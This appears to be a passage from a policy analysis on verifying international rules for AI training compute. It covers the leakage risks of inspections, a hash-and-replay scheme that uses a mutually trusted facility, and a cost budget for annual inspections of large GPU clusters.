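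Inspecting a cluster's design can also expose trade secrets, though this is a smaller problem. To find out how many chips can work on one job, inspectors have to study the cables and switch settings, which may be the parts of the design that the operator spent years improving. Chip counts and power use reveal much less, and outsiders can already estimate both from public information.

Daley points out that even summary data reveals more as it accumulates. A series of reports that disclose only totals can show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and patterns of chip failures can show how reliable a country's computing base is. A rival government can combine these reports with satellite images, job advertisements and research papers. A chemical company's past production figures usually lose value with time, but an old training log could still reveal a method that works.

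Military use adds another difficulty because commercial and intelligence work may share a computing cluster, whereas a government can keep a nerve-agent defence laboratory separate from an ordinary solvent plant.

### Checking a run without seeing it

The restricted chemical library suggests one answer, which is to build a tool that can answer the inspectors' question and nothing else. For AI, Harack and colleagues propose special-purpose verification hardware in data centres, together with a "mutually verified data center" that both sides trust to process confidential material. One way to combine them would be:

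1. Before anyone uses the trusted facility, experts from both sides examine its building, chips and software.
2. While a developer trains a model, the verification hardware records short codes calculated from the weights and other data. A code reveals almost nothing about the original data, but changing the data changes the code.
3. After training, inspectors choose segments of the run at random.
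4. The developer sends the encrypted files for those segments to the trusted facility, where it can't substitute different files because the codes would no longer match.
5. The facility repeats the segments and tells the inspectors only whether the results agree. It then erases the files.

The inspectors never see the weights or the data. The developer has to trust that the facility contains no hidden transmitter, and the inspectors that it can't produce a false pass, so both need to examine it thoroughly. That is easier for one small facility than for every data centre in a country. Putting the facility on the developer's campus would avoid moving the weights, but inspectors might then worry about who had access to it between visits.

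The recording hardware is the weaker part, because if it monitors only some of a site's chips, a developer could train an undeclared model on the others.

Harack and colleagues think governments could not verify rules on data-centre computation today but could after about five years of serious effort. That forecast covers the technology and its installation, but a government would still have to agree to let foreign equipment into buildings that might be used for intelligence work.

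Daley sets a further test, filterability, which requires that the inspected side be able to confirm for itself what the other side collected, kept and disclosed. Engineers should also test how much leaks when somebody asks many questions and combines the answers with other data. For example, a pass or fail for one training run reveals little, but a dated list of every result shows how often the developer trains. Daley cites recent work that measured and reduced such leakage in six limited tasks, but nobody has shown that the method would work against a hostile government. He expects some leakage to remain whatever engineers do.

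### A budget for inspecting large clusters

The calculation assumes that inspectors visit every cluster of more than 10,000 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, once a year. The number of such clusters is the least certain input, so the calculation uses three values, 50, 200 and 500. The highest matches a 2023 estimate of the number of data centres above 10 megawatts, slightly less power than 10,000 H100s draw. Many of those data centres held no AI chips, but operators have built many more data centres since.

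The other assumptions are:

- A visit takes 20 inspector days, as at a Schedule 2 chemical site. An inspector costs $250,000 a year and spends 100 days a year on visits, so each visit costs $50,000 in staff time.
- Four inspectors travel to each site, at $5,000 each.
- The host government spends $220,000 per visit and the operator $110,000, which is about double the American estimates of 1999 to allow for inflation.
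- A central office of 40 people, who process declarations and maintain the software, costs $10 million a year.

| Clusters | Inspectors needed | Cost of visits | Total with central office |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | $20 million | $30 million |
| 200 | 40 | $80 million | $90 million |
| 500 | 100 | $200 million | $210 million |

Each visit costs $400,000, or about 0.13% of the price of the chips at a site with 10,000 chips at $30,000 each. The inspectorate pays only $70,000 of this, so with 200 clusters its yearly budget, including the central office, would be $24 million. Host governments and operators bear the rest, which would probably shrink as they gained experience. If that share halved, the total yearly cost for 200 clusters would drop from $90 million to $57 million.

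This budget covers counting chips and checking records, but not repeating parts of training runs, which could cost more than all the visits. Repeating 30 of a run's 1,000 segments takes 3% of the original computation. For a run of 10^26 operations, that is about 2.5 million chip-hours, or $5 million at $2 an hour. With 25 such models a year, the annual cost would be about $126 million, and it would rise in proportion to the size of the runs.

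Repeating only five segments would cut the cost to about $840,000 per model. But if a developer had faked 10% of the segments, the chance of selecting at least one faked segment would fall from 96% with 30 segments to 41% with five. Inspectors could instead repeat 30 segments for five randomly chosen models and five segments for the other 20, at a total cost of about $42 million. A developer that didn't know which group its model was in would face about a 52% chance of detection.
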